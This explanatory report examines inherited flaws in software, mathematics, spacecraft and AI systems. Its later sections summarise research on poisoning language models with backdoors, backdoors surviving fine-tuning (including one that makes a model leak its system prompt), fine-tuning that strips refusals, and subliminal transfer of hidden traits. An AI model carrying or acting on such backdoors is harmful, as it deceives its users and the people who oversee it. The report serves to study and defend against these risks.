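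One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw was in a feature added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins, and it outlasted their study by two decades. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings, at a few hundred dollars each.

Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, though Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical. It began as a programming mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, so the flaw's survival is better explained by the limits of the testing methods than by neglect.

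A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is better evidence of neglect. Anthropic rated it high severity. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that FreeBSD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both used code from the University of Michigan. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the code a year later without the fix. The post argues that the model merely recalled the old fix from its training data. If so, the discovery is weaker evidence of the model's skill, but it also means that a fix had been available for as long as FreeBSD had the flaw.

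Other searches also found old flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a server. The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on four flaws in EPICS, which controls particle accelerators and other laboratory equipment. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and an AI system from another company, Causal Security, found them in under four hours.

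Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by May. Most of the model's findings appear to be real. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that, by 2 November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the model's 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software and confirmed 94 per cent of those. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, Carlini and colleagues found that human experts gave the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time.

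These searches prove that serious flaws can survive decades of use and repeated review, but not that old code is more dangerous per line than new code. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws are ten or twenty years old, but researchers naturally publicise the oldest ones, and the dashboard does not list ages. A fair comparison would need the age of every flaw and the amount of code of each age that the model searched.

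Vulnerabilities differ from other flaws because attackers deliberately look for inputs that ordinary users would never produce. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a program can withstand an attack, though they are better evidence that it will keep working for ordinary users.

### Rechecking a 15,000-page proof

Mathematicians inherit components too, because they build new proofs on old theorems that few of them have checked. A large example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification lists them all. Its proof is 15,000 pages long, a length reflected in the titles of *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) and Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*.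 In 2015, a group of mathematicians was partway through rewriting the proof by hand.

Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, but the proof had a serious gap. The part on quasithin groups relied on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,000 pages, and the list of groups did not change.

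Mathematics is a useful comparison because a theorem, unlike a guidance unit, cannot leave its operating envelope. A proof that was sound when finished is still sound, so rechecking it can reveal only flaws that were there from the start. The quasithin gap supports both trusting old parts and rechecking them, because mathematicians were right to rely on the theorem even though its proof was incomplete for about twenty years.

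People can also trust an old argument because they trust its author. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) concerns a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. A proof-checking system from Axiom Math found that Aumann had stated one assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew this. Apparently none of them had checked the missing step, though the title's "broken" is a strong word for such a gap.

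The programs that check proofs are themselves inherited components. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, let it accept a short bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, though Lean's developers had already fixed it in a test version. Such a bug is easier to deal with than an error buried in 15,000 pages, because anyone can recheck existing proofs with the corrected version.

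### Finding flaws is now cheaper than fixing them

The main reason for passing over old components is that review time is scarce, so that reason weakens as inspection takes less time. The time needed has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's AI produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in about eleven days.

Fixing what an inspection finds has not become cheaper to the same extent. Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded the figures on Anthropic's dashboard in May, so one can compare them with November's:

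| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled. Some may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and these may include false alarms. Others were too recent for anyone to have fixed. Still, someone who understands each project has to decide whether the report matters and change the code without breaking anything else, and in an old project that person may have left.

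A patch also does nothing until people install it. Anthropic expects the EDK II fix to take months to reach servers in use. Krell says laboratories running EPICS often leave their software unchanged for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments.

Finding a flaw can increase the danger for a while. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model found a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) describes governments and organisations around the world rushing to fix their websites. Details had leaked online, and attempted attacks surged while researchers worked on the problem, according to *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026). Leaving the flaw undiscovered would not have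 been safe either, since attackers can use AI to search the same code. But an organisation that plans to re-examine its old software should first find out who can repair it and how quickly they can get the repair to users.

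## How can inherited parts be brought under review, and does it help?

AI has made it easy to search old code, but many inherited parts are not code, and examining an old part alone may not reveal a mismatch with the new system. Space agencies, accident investigators and standards bodies have proposed several ways to make engineers compare a part's old use with its new one. Some of these methods take little effort, and in the Ariane 5 accident the right comparison would have exposed the fault. But nobody seems to have measured whether organisations that adopt these methods have fewer failures.

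### Deciding whether to reuse a part

Lewis and Speece wrote their reuse procedure with engineers from several large space companies. It mainly addresses the habit of assuming, when bidding for a project, that an old part can be reused without changes. The team makes up to six decisions, called gates, and records its reasons in a "reuse plan".

Suppose a team wants to reuse an antenna that its makers tested down to −100 °C, but the new mission will cool it to −120 °C. These temperatures are made up, but Lewis and Speece mention an antenna that gets colder than its qualification limit as a typical problem.

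| Gate | What the team has to decide | Result for the antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification certified | Is the record of its design, parts and tests complete and reliable? | No, one vibration report is missing |
| Qualification completion | Is filling the gap worth the time and money? | Yes, the maker still has the data |
| Compatible | Does the record cover everything the new mission needs? | No, it falls 20 degrees short |
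| Program baseline change | Can the mission ask less of the antenna? | No, the spacecraft cannot keep it warmer |
| Use without modification | Could the existing design pass a harder test? | Probably, so the team tests it at −130 °C |
| Modify product | Could a changed design meet the need? | The team considers this only if the test fails |

If the antenna passes, the team can use it unaltered with ten degrees to spare. If it fails and the team changes the design, the procedure requires the changed antenna to meet the same design, manufacturing and testing standards as a completely new product. Lewis and Speece explain that changes can interact with existing features in ways that analysis does not predict. The team must also plan and budget for an alternative in case the test fails, so that nobody can later treat the extra work as a surprise.

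An independent board of specialists, ideally including somebody who knows the old product, makes the technical assessments so that budgets and schedules don't influence them. The board makes recommendations and can raise objections through a separate channel, but managers have the final say on reuse. Leaving the decision to managers is reasonable because they answer for the whole project, but they may also be the people who promised the savings from reuse.

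A review typically takes only about a working week, though the board should ideally keep the same members for years. The checklists contain 65 hardware questions and about 40 software questions, including whether a list of known faults exists and whether one of the original developers can help. Getting help from an original developer is one of the few direct remedies for lost knowledge. Lewis and Speece warn against using the checklists as a box-ticking exercise.

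They also want teams to revisit the decision whenever something changes, and one of their cases shows why. Several spacecraft used flight software copied from an earlier mission. Engineers on the original mission later found that a protective routine could detect a stalled task but did nothing about it. They corrected their own copy without telling two missions that had already taken the software. Two of seven missions flew without the correction, and one was nearly lost. Reviewers could not have asked about the fault when the software was copied, because nobody had found it yet. But with a list of everyone using the software, the engineers would have known whom to warn.

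Lewis and Speece call the procedure a "conceptual approach". They say several programmes were trying it but give no results. Their cases of failed reuse are evidence that projects need some kind of procedure, but not that this one works.

### Mars Observer and the inheritance review

NASA had recommended something similar 16 years earlier, after losing contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory recorded the lesson in NASA's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995). The project had planned to use inherited designs for many of the spacecraft's subsystems. Over more than eight years of development, engineers modified many of these designs so extensively that "their heritage was lost". They left others unchanged, but these came from spacecraft that orbited the Earth, and nobody requalified them for a three-year interplanetary mission.

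NASA gives three examples:

- Engineers had not fully qualified the tubes in the radio amplifiers to operate through the shock of explosive devices firing.
- The system that pressurised the propellant was not robust enough for a long mission.
- The software for managing faults came from military weather satellites, and the project did not fully understand its algorithms.

The lesson does not identify any of these as the cause of the loss. It recommends an "inheritance review" covering the differences between a design's previous use and its planned one. Reviewers should check whether the design suits the new mission, whether any planned changes are necessary, whether it needs more testing, and what risks its known problems carry. They should repeat the review after any major change to the mission. Mars Observer is a good argument for doing so, because its claim of heritage was fair at the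 start but had become untrue by the end.

The laboratory approved this lesson in October 1994, almost ten years before Genesis crashed with electronics that reviewers had wrongly trusted as heritage. Writing the advice down was evidently not enough. The crash is weak evidence against inheritance reviews, because a review can only help if people hold one and look at the right equipment. But it is a reason to make the review a required step. Engineers could find the lesson by searching the file for "inherited designs", but they have little reason to search if they already trust the old part.

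### Declaring a part's limits

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board was more concerned with assumptions that reviewers could not see. It thought Ariane's engineers had assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and it preferred to assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct. Applying this rule to every program would remove much of the saving from reuse, so it makes most sense for software whose failure could end the mission.

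The board's less demanding proposal was that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits, just as the extension reel's instructions give a maximum current. The guidance unit's specification did not mention the limits that resulted from how its makers built it. The board believed that stating them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives from the equipment, then check those assumptions against the equipment's declared restrictions. It also advises them to include trajectory data in specifications and to extend the tests of existing equipment where their coverage has gaps.

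The board also wanted reviews to include people from outside the project, and reviewers to consider the substance of an argument rather than just confirm that somebody had done a check. The second recommendation is probably more useful, because outsiders may be free of the project's budget and still share the industry's beliefs. Outside experts had already taken part in Ariane's reviews, and the outside Red Team on Genesis shared the project's trust in heritage.

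Some of the board's recommendations would help even if every reviewer missed the flaw, though they do not bring inherited parts under review. The board advised switching off any function not needed in flight, which would have prevented the overflow. It also advised that sensors should keep sending their best estimates after an error.

### Would a written check have saved Ariane 5?

In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) went further, arguing that programmers should write down the assumptions behind each reusable piece of code as a "precondition" that its inputs must meet. Here, the precondition would have required the horizontal bias to stay below a stated maximum. Software tools can copy preconditions into the documentation, and a program can test them as it runs.

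Jézéquel and Meyer called the accident a "reuse specification error". They argued that the analysis showing the number could not overflow was right for Ariane 4, but that the limit appeared only in an obscure part of a document. If the code had stated the limit as a precondition, in their view, any competent quality team would have checked it against the new rocket, which would probably have prevented the crash. Meyer had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company sold Eiffel, a programming language with such checks built in.

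Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that the omissions that defeated the real reviews would have defeated this one too. For the written check to help reviewers, five things had to happen:

1. The developers had to write the check, and write it correctly.
2. The reviewers had to include somebody who understood the whole rocket.
3. The reviewers had to read the code.
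4. They had to give this check enough attention among all the others.
5. They had to have the Ariane 5 trajectory.

Garlington had reasons to doubt each of these. The developers had thought an overflow improbable, the supplier was responsible for the guidance unit rather than the rocket, and the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification. Even Jézéquel and Meyer's sample check had mistakes. It set no lower limit, and it tested an integer, although the failure came while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. In the printed version of their article, the check correctly uses a floating-point number.

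Nobody can put real probabilities on these steps. But if each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

The check would not have helped much in testing either, because nobody ran the real unit on the new trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer accepted that engineers would probably have switched such checks off in flight to save processing time. Leaving them on might have made no difference, because a failed check raises an exception and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

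Written checks also have drawbacks. Somebody has to write and review them, and a program tested with the checks on differs slightly from the one that flies with them off. Garlington noted that engineers could test both versions, but this would take time from other tests.

The two sides may have disagreed less than this suggests. Jézéquel later called the article "much less ambitious" than Garlington had taken it to be, and Meyer (2000) denied claiming that the language alone would have prevented the error.

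Garlington's argument is stronger against a written check alone than against the board's proposals, which combine declared limits with trajectory data in the specification. Someone with both documents could compare the limits with the trajectory data without reading any code. Garlington preferred a test of the complete system, which the board also recommended. Such a test would have exposed the overflow even if nobody had written the assumption down, but it costs more and covers only the conditions engineers choose to simulate.

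Le Lann (1996) argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the mistake was in how engineers had specified the whole system, not in the software. Under his approach, a project can safely reuse a design if the problem the design originally solved was at least as demanding as the new one. The Ariane 4 guidance unit fails this test because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4.

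This rule is attractive because it separates inherited designs that need a fresh review from those that don't. But engineers can apply it only if they have fully specified both problems. Le Lann himself complains that Ariane's engineers had not explicitly listed horizontal velocity as something that mattered. They might therefore have applied his rule and still passed the unit.

### JAXA's search for similar weaknesses

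After correcting the exciter and the power controller on H3, JAXA set out to check whether other equipment had similar weaknesses. It based the search on its three possible explanations for the failure, and chose equipment of these kinds:

- Equipment in use since H-II that is hard to make or inspect, and whose condition could change in flight. Fitting parts into a cramped space is one warning sign.
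- Electrical equipment with a basic design from before H-II that H3 had taken over unchanged, if nobody had reassessed whether its parts could bear their loads.
- Protective devices of any age that do nothing in normal operation, if their failure could end a mission.

A subcommittee of Japan's science ministry, MEXT, accepted this plan for H3 and later rockets in *Ｈ３ロケット試験機１号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る調査・安全小委員会 報告書* (2023). It observed that JAXA had been working to improve reliability since an H-IIA failure about 20 years earlier, but had not gone back to look for latent flaws in an exciter of which nearly 200 units had flown. Insufficient checking of flight-proven equipment had also contributed to the loss of another Japanese rocket, Epsilon No. 6. MEXT considered the two cases different in detail, but asked JAXA to rethink how it treats proven equipment during development.

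JAXA's criteria are useful because they select parts by why a flaw might have survived, not just by age, which keeps the search small enough to be practical. But JAXA derived them from one accident whose cause it never proved. They concern physical and electrical weaknesses, so they would probably not have led anyone to the overflow in Ariane's software. The glued adapter that failed on H3 No. 8 would not have met them either. MEXT's report contains no results from the search, so we can't tell from it how many other weaknesses JAXA found.

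The corrections to H3 also show that engineers had some reason to fear redesigning old equipment. To keep the exciter's transistor within its voltage rating, JAXA selected different combinations of transistors and resistors, but this made the exciter spark less often. On H-IIA, the new spark rate stayed within the range covered by earlier tests. H3 flies for longer, so its voltage and temperature fall further, and JAXA had to plan more ignition tests in case the rate dropped below that range.

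JAXA first planned to strengthen the controller's protective diode, but removed it after finding that the equipment downstream could withstand the voltage without protection. MEXT also expected all the modified equipment to be tested together before the next launch. A project that re-examines an old part should therefore set aside time and money to check the correction as well as to find the flaw.

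This work depends on having enough experienced people, and a checklist cannot fully replace them when they retire. In *H-IIA/Bロケットが遺したもの*, Suzuki (鈴木), who was responsible for H-IIA launches at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, attributes the rocket's run of successes partly to engineers who understood the reasons behind each procedure, but thinks the company never escaped its dependence on manpower and individual ability.

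### When past use counts as proof

Safety standards set conditions under which a good record can replace some of the usual evidence. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can argue that a component is "proven in use" if the component is unchanged, the conditions of use match, and there is enough documented experience to show that dangerous faults are unlikely. These requirements address the tendency to treat any run of successes as proof of safety.

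A part may need a very large amount of operating experience. For systems that operate continuously, the standard's lowest safety level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and its highest less than one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule for a clean record, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure at the lowest level and 300 million at the highest. Ten thousand identical units running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate 300 million hours. The maker of a common industrial sensor might manage that, but a rocket programme could not. The hours count only if users would have noticed and reported a failure.

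The condition that past use match the new use would have excluded Ariane 5's guidance unit, whatever its record on Ariane 4. But a record of past use can't replace examining the design, and no number of successful flights would have revealed the overstressed transistor in H3's exciter.

### Measuring the benefit

There seems to be no published before-and-after comparison for any of these remedies. The nearest statistical evidence is the study by Azizian and colleagues mentioned earlier, which found no significant correlation between readiness assessments and programme performance. But those assessments score a technology's maturity, which is different from comparing an old part's limits with its new use. Managers may also order more assessments for programmes that already look risky, which would hide any benefit.

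There is better evidence that reviews of inherited components can find problems, though on the missions Barley and colleagues studied, the reviews found them too late to fix cheaply. This supports holding such reviews before a project commits to a design, as Lewis and Speece also advise.

Nine successes with the corrected exciter on H3's later flights would prove very little about whether it is more reliable than the old one. Even if the old exciter failed once in every 100 uses, it would have a 91 per cent chance of working nine times in a row.

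Launch records in general are not much more help. Suppose flaws in inherited parts destroy 2 per cent of rockets, and better review would halve that. A study would need about 2,300 launches with the better review and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could more practically plant known mismatches in a set of old design documents and test whether reviewers who follow a reuse procedure find more of them than those who do not.

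## Do flaws in reused AI components pass to the systems built on them?

In experiments, flaws in reused models and data pass to new systems, though further training often weakens them. Copied code has also spread the same security hole through several widely used programs. An inheritance review works best when engineers can examine the old part and compare its limits with the new use. They can do that with an antenna, but an AI model has no engineering drawings, and its makers cannot list everything it might do. Companies reuse models anyway because adapting one costs far less than training a large one from scratch.

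### What an AI product inherits

Suppose a travel company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It downloads a base model, trains it further on a few thousand of the company's past conversations, and runs it with software somebody else wrote. The company built very little of this system itself.

| Inherited component | What it does | How a flaw could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | The numbers that determine how the model responds | The product starts with whatever behaviour the weights produce |
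| Training data | The text and other material a model learns from | Every model trained on it can learn the same errors |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units, called tokens, that the model processes | If it handles a language badly, so may every model that uses it |
| Reward model | Scores answers during training, so that the model learns to give high-scoring ones | Models learn to please a scorer with the wrong preferences |
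| Test set | Measures how well a model performs | A gap in the tests hides the same weakness in every model |
| Serving software | Runs the model and passes requests to it | A security hole exposes every server that uses the software in the same way |

The travel company's extra training is called fine-tuning, which adjusts a working model using a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Many developers use a method called LoRA, which takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers to use alongside them.

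Distillation is another way to reuse a model. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This works even if the developer never sees the teacher's weights.

An engineer with a clear drawing and a coordinate system could have seen that the switches on Genesis were upside down. Nobody can check a model's weights that way, because a large model has billions of them, the training process sets their values automatically, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "never reveal a customer's address". Researchers can find some meaningful patterns inside a model, but developers mostly judge it by testing what it does. Like Ariane 4's flights, these tests can reveal a flaw only if they include the conditions that trigger it.

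### How much reuse there is

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The committees' chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

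Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives several of the committees' figures:

- Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models.
- Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An assistant built this way handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
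- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model of its own in the coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Earlier research supports this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. By March 2026, Qwen was the largest model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

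Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model many times without putting it in a product, or download it once and serve millions of people. The chairmen also want to restrict Chinese models, and they describe the three companies as illustrations rather than a representative sample. Still, the companies themselves supplied much of the information about their use, and it leaves little doubt that large products depend on models made elsewhere. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

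### Flaws that enter through training data

Developers train large models on more text than they can read. A model with 13 billion weights might learn from 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 1,500 years to read it all. Developers often take this text from the public web, where strangers can change it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a large amount of good training text can offset a little bad text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones generally learned from more text, as is standard.

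The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each model's training data to teach it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers treated a rise of more than 50 in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is, as a sign of success. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by over 200.

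The 250 documents made up only about one in 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. If that were right, an attack that needed 250 documents on the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 on the largest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of planted examples still mattered far more than their share of the total.

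This is strong evidence that adding good data does not reliably dilute bad data, at least for simple behaviours in models of this size. It is weaker evidence about accidental errors, because the planted documents all linked one unusual phrase to one behaviour, and nothing else in the training data contradicted them. When a web page contains an ordinary mistake, other pages usually give the correct information.

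The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor learned this way would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the data.

### What survives fine-tuning

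Fine-tuning a downloaded model may not remove its flaws. Researchers usually test this with backdoors, because they know what they planted and can check for it afterwards. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), this behaviour persisted through safety training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

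Later experiments suggest that fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that backdoors made by several existing methods lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness after repeated fine-tuning.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a test of whether a backdoor survives the kind of fine-tuning a downstream developer might do. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it and may want to keep private. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, an unrelated task. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who checked only its performance would have seen nothing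 wrong.

With a success rate of 40 per cent, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once 92 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. A developer who measured a fall in the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 40 would have made the product somewhat safer, but could not treat the backdoor as gone.

Fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place because the new examples never trigger it, so they don't train the model to behave differently when it is triggered. Developers also try to prevent "forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that methods designed to reduce forgetting tended to preserve backdoors too. This is probably because such methods can't distinguish the old behaviours the developer wants to keep from the rest.

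Some of this research makes inheritance look more likely than it normally is. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* both present backdoors designed to last. They show what a skilled attacker might achieve, but nobody designs an accidental flaw to last. If such a flaw appears often in ordinary use, the developer's own training examples may correct it.

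An accidental flaw that appears only in unusual conditions could behave more like a backdoor. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This could be an unintended side effect of training, and a company fine-tuning such a model to handle delivery complaints would have little reason to include examples that reveal it. But a finding about a base model does not show that the flaw survives in any particular product.

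Systems built on a model can also lose its good properties, such as its safeguards. The committees report an assessment of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in which deliberate modifications costing about $4,400 cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A downstream developer therefore has to test whether the safeguards still work, as well as checking for inherited flaws.

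### Traits that pass through distillation

A student model will copy a teacher's mistakes if they appear in the answers it learns from. A developer can try to prevent this by filtering those answers, but filtering may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download:

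1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They removed any answers that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, starting from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They fine-tuned a second student on numbers from a model with no such instruction, for comparison.
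5. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The effect appeared again and could be very large. In a version with politicians instead of animals, a student model based on Qwen answered "Donald Trump" about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.06 per cent for the comparison student. Yet a statistical test could hardly distinguish the numbers produced by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. The test scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so someone reviewing the data would probably have approved it.

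The effect also varied. It was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, and weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest the problem may be avoidable because Ministral showed so little of the effect, though they do not know what makes it different.

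The teacher and student normally have to share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers have not observed the effect between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers shifts in nearly the same direction, which also represents cats in the student. A model with a different base represents cats differently, so the same numbers do not have this effect.

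Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by cancelling the shift in trained students, which removed more than half of the behaviour. When they cancelled the corresponding shift in the teacher before it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it also shows that researchers who know what to look for can partly read a model's weights.

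### How worrying is subliminal learning?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers. The effect appeared when they used LoRA and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA-style training.

How strongly a trait passed from teacher to student also depended on the instructions the student received. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none.

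Subliminal learning may matter more than the word "artifact" suggests, even though these results make it look fragile. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so the companies that use it are likely to include those with the least money for testing. A company may also give its product the same instructions during training and in use, and the effect was usually strongest when the two matched.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not published how that service works, so no one outside the company can tell whether it used something like LoRA. The service is no longer available for those models, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and distillation between different models to future work.

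The danger is further limited because hidden traits pass this way only between models that share a base model. The House committees accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. If those companies start from their own base models, they should not pick up hidden traits this way, though they could still copy any errors that appear in the answers. A company that uses one version of its model to write training data for another version has more reason to worry.

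*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that may be able to find and block a hidden trait without anyone having to know in advance what it is. So far its developers have tested it on only one model, with LoRA. The method also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, which a backdoor would not do because it stays hidden until triggered.

### A security hole copied between serving programs

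The clearest evidence from real products is for flaws that spread through copied code. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo found nearly the same flaw in several programs that companies use to run AI models. The programs accepted data over a network connection without checking who had sent it, and processed it in a way that could let the sender run commands on the server. An attacker might then steal data or take over other machines.

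Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then looked for it elsewhere. By November 2025 the projects had responded in different ways:

| Program | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Newer engine unaffected; older engine left unfixed |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Fixed only partly |
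| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | Not fixed |

Lumelsky traces part of the spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that its programmers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's programmers had borrowed from both. The article gives less evidence of copying by Meta's and NVIDIA's programmers, who might instead have picked up the unsafe practice from a popular software library. The library offered the unsafe function as a convenience, and its documentation gave little warning.

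The danger to any particular company is also hard to judge. Oligo, which sells a product for detecting such problems, found thousands of network connections of this type open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working AI services. But an open connection doesn't prove that the program behind it had the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw in vLLM, describes it as affecting only the older engine when it runs across several machines.

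Lumelsky counts vLLM's flaw as fixed because the safer engine had become the default. According to OpenCVE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), however, vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, because repairing it would have required extensive changes and they expected few people to use the affected configuration. They advised anyone who did to keep it on a secure network. This was reasonable for vLLM's own users, most of whom could use the new engine, but it did not help projects that had already copied the old code.

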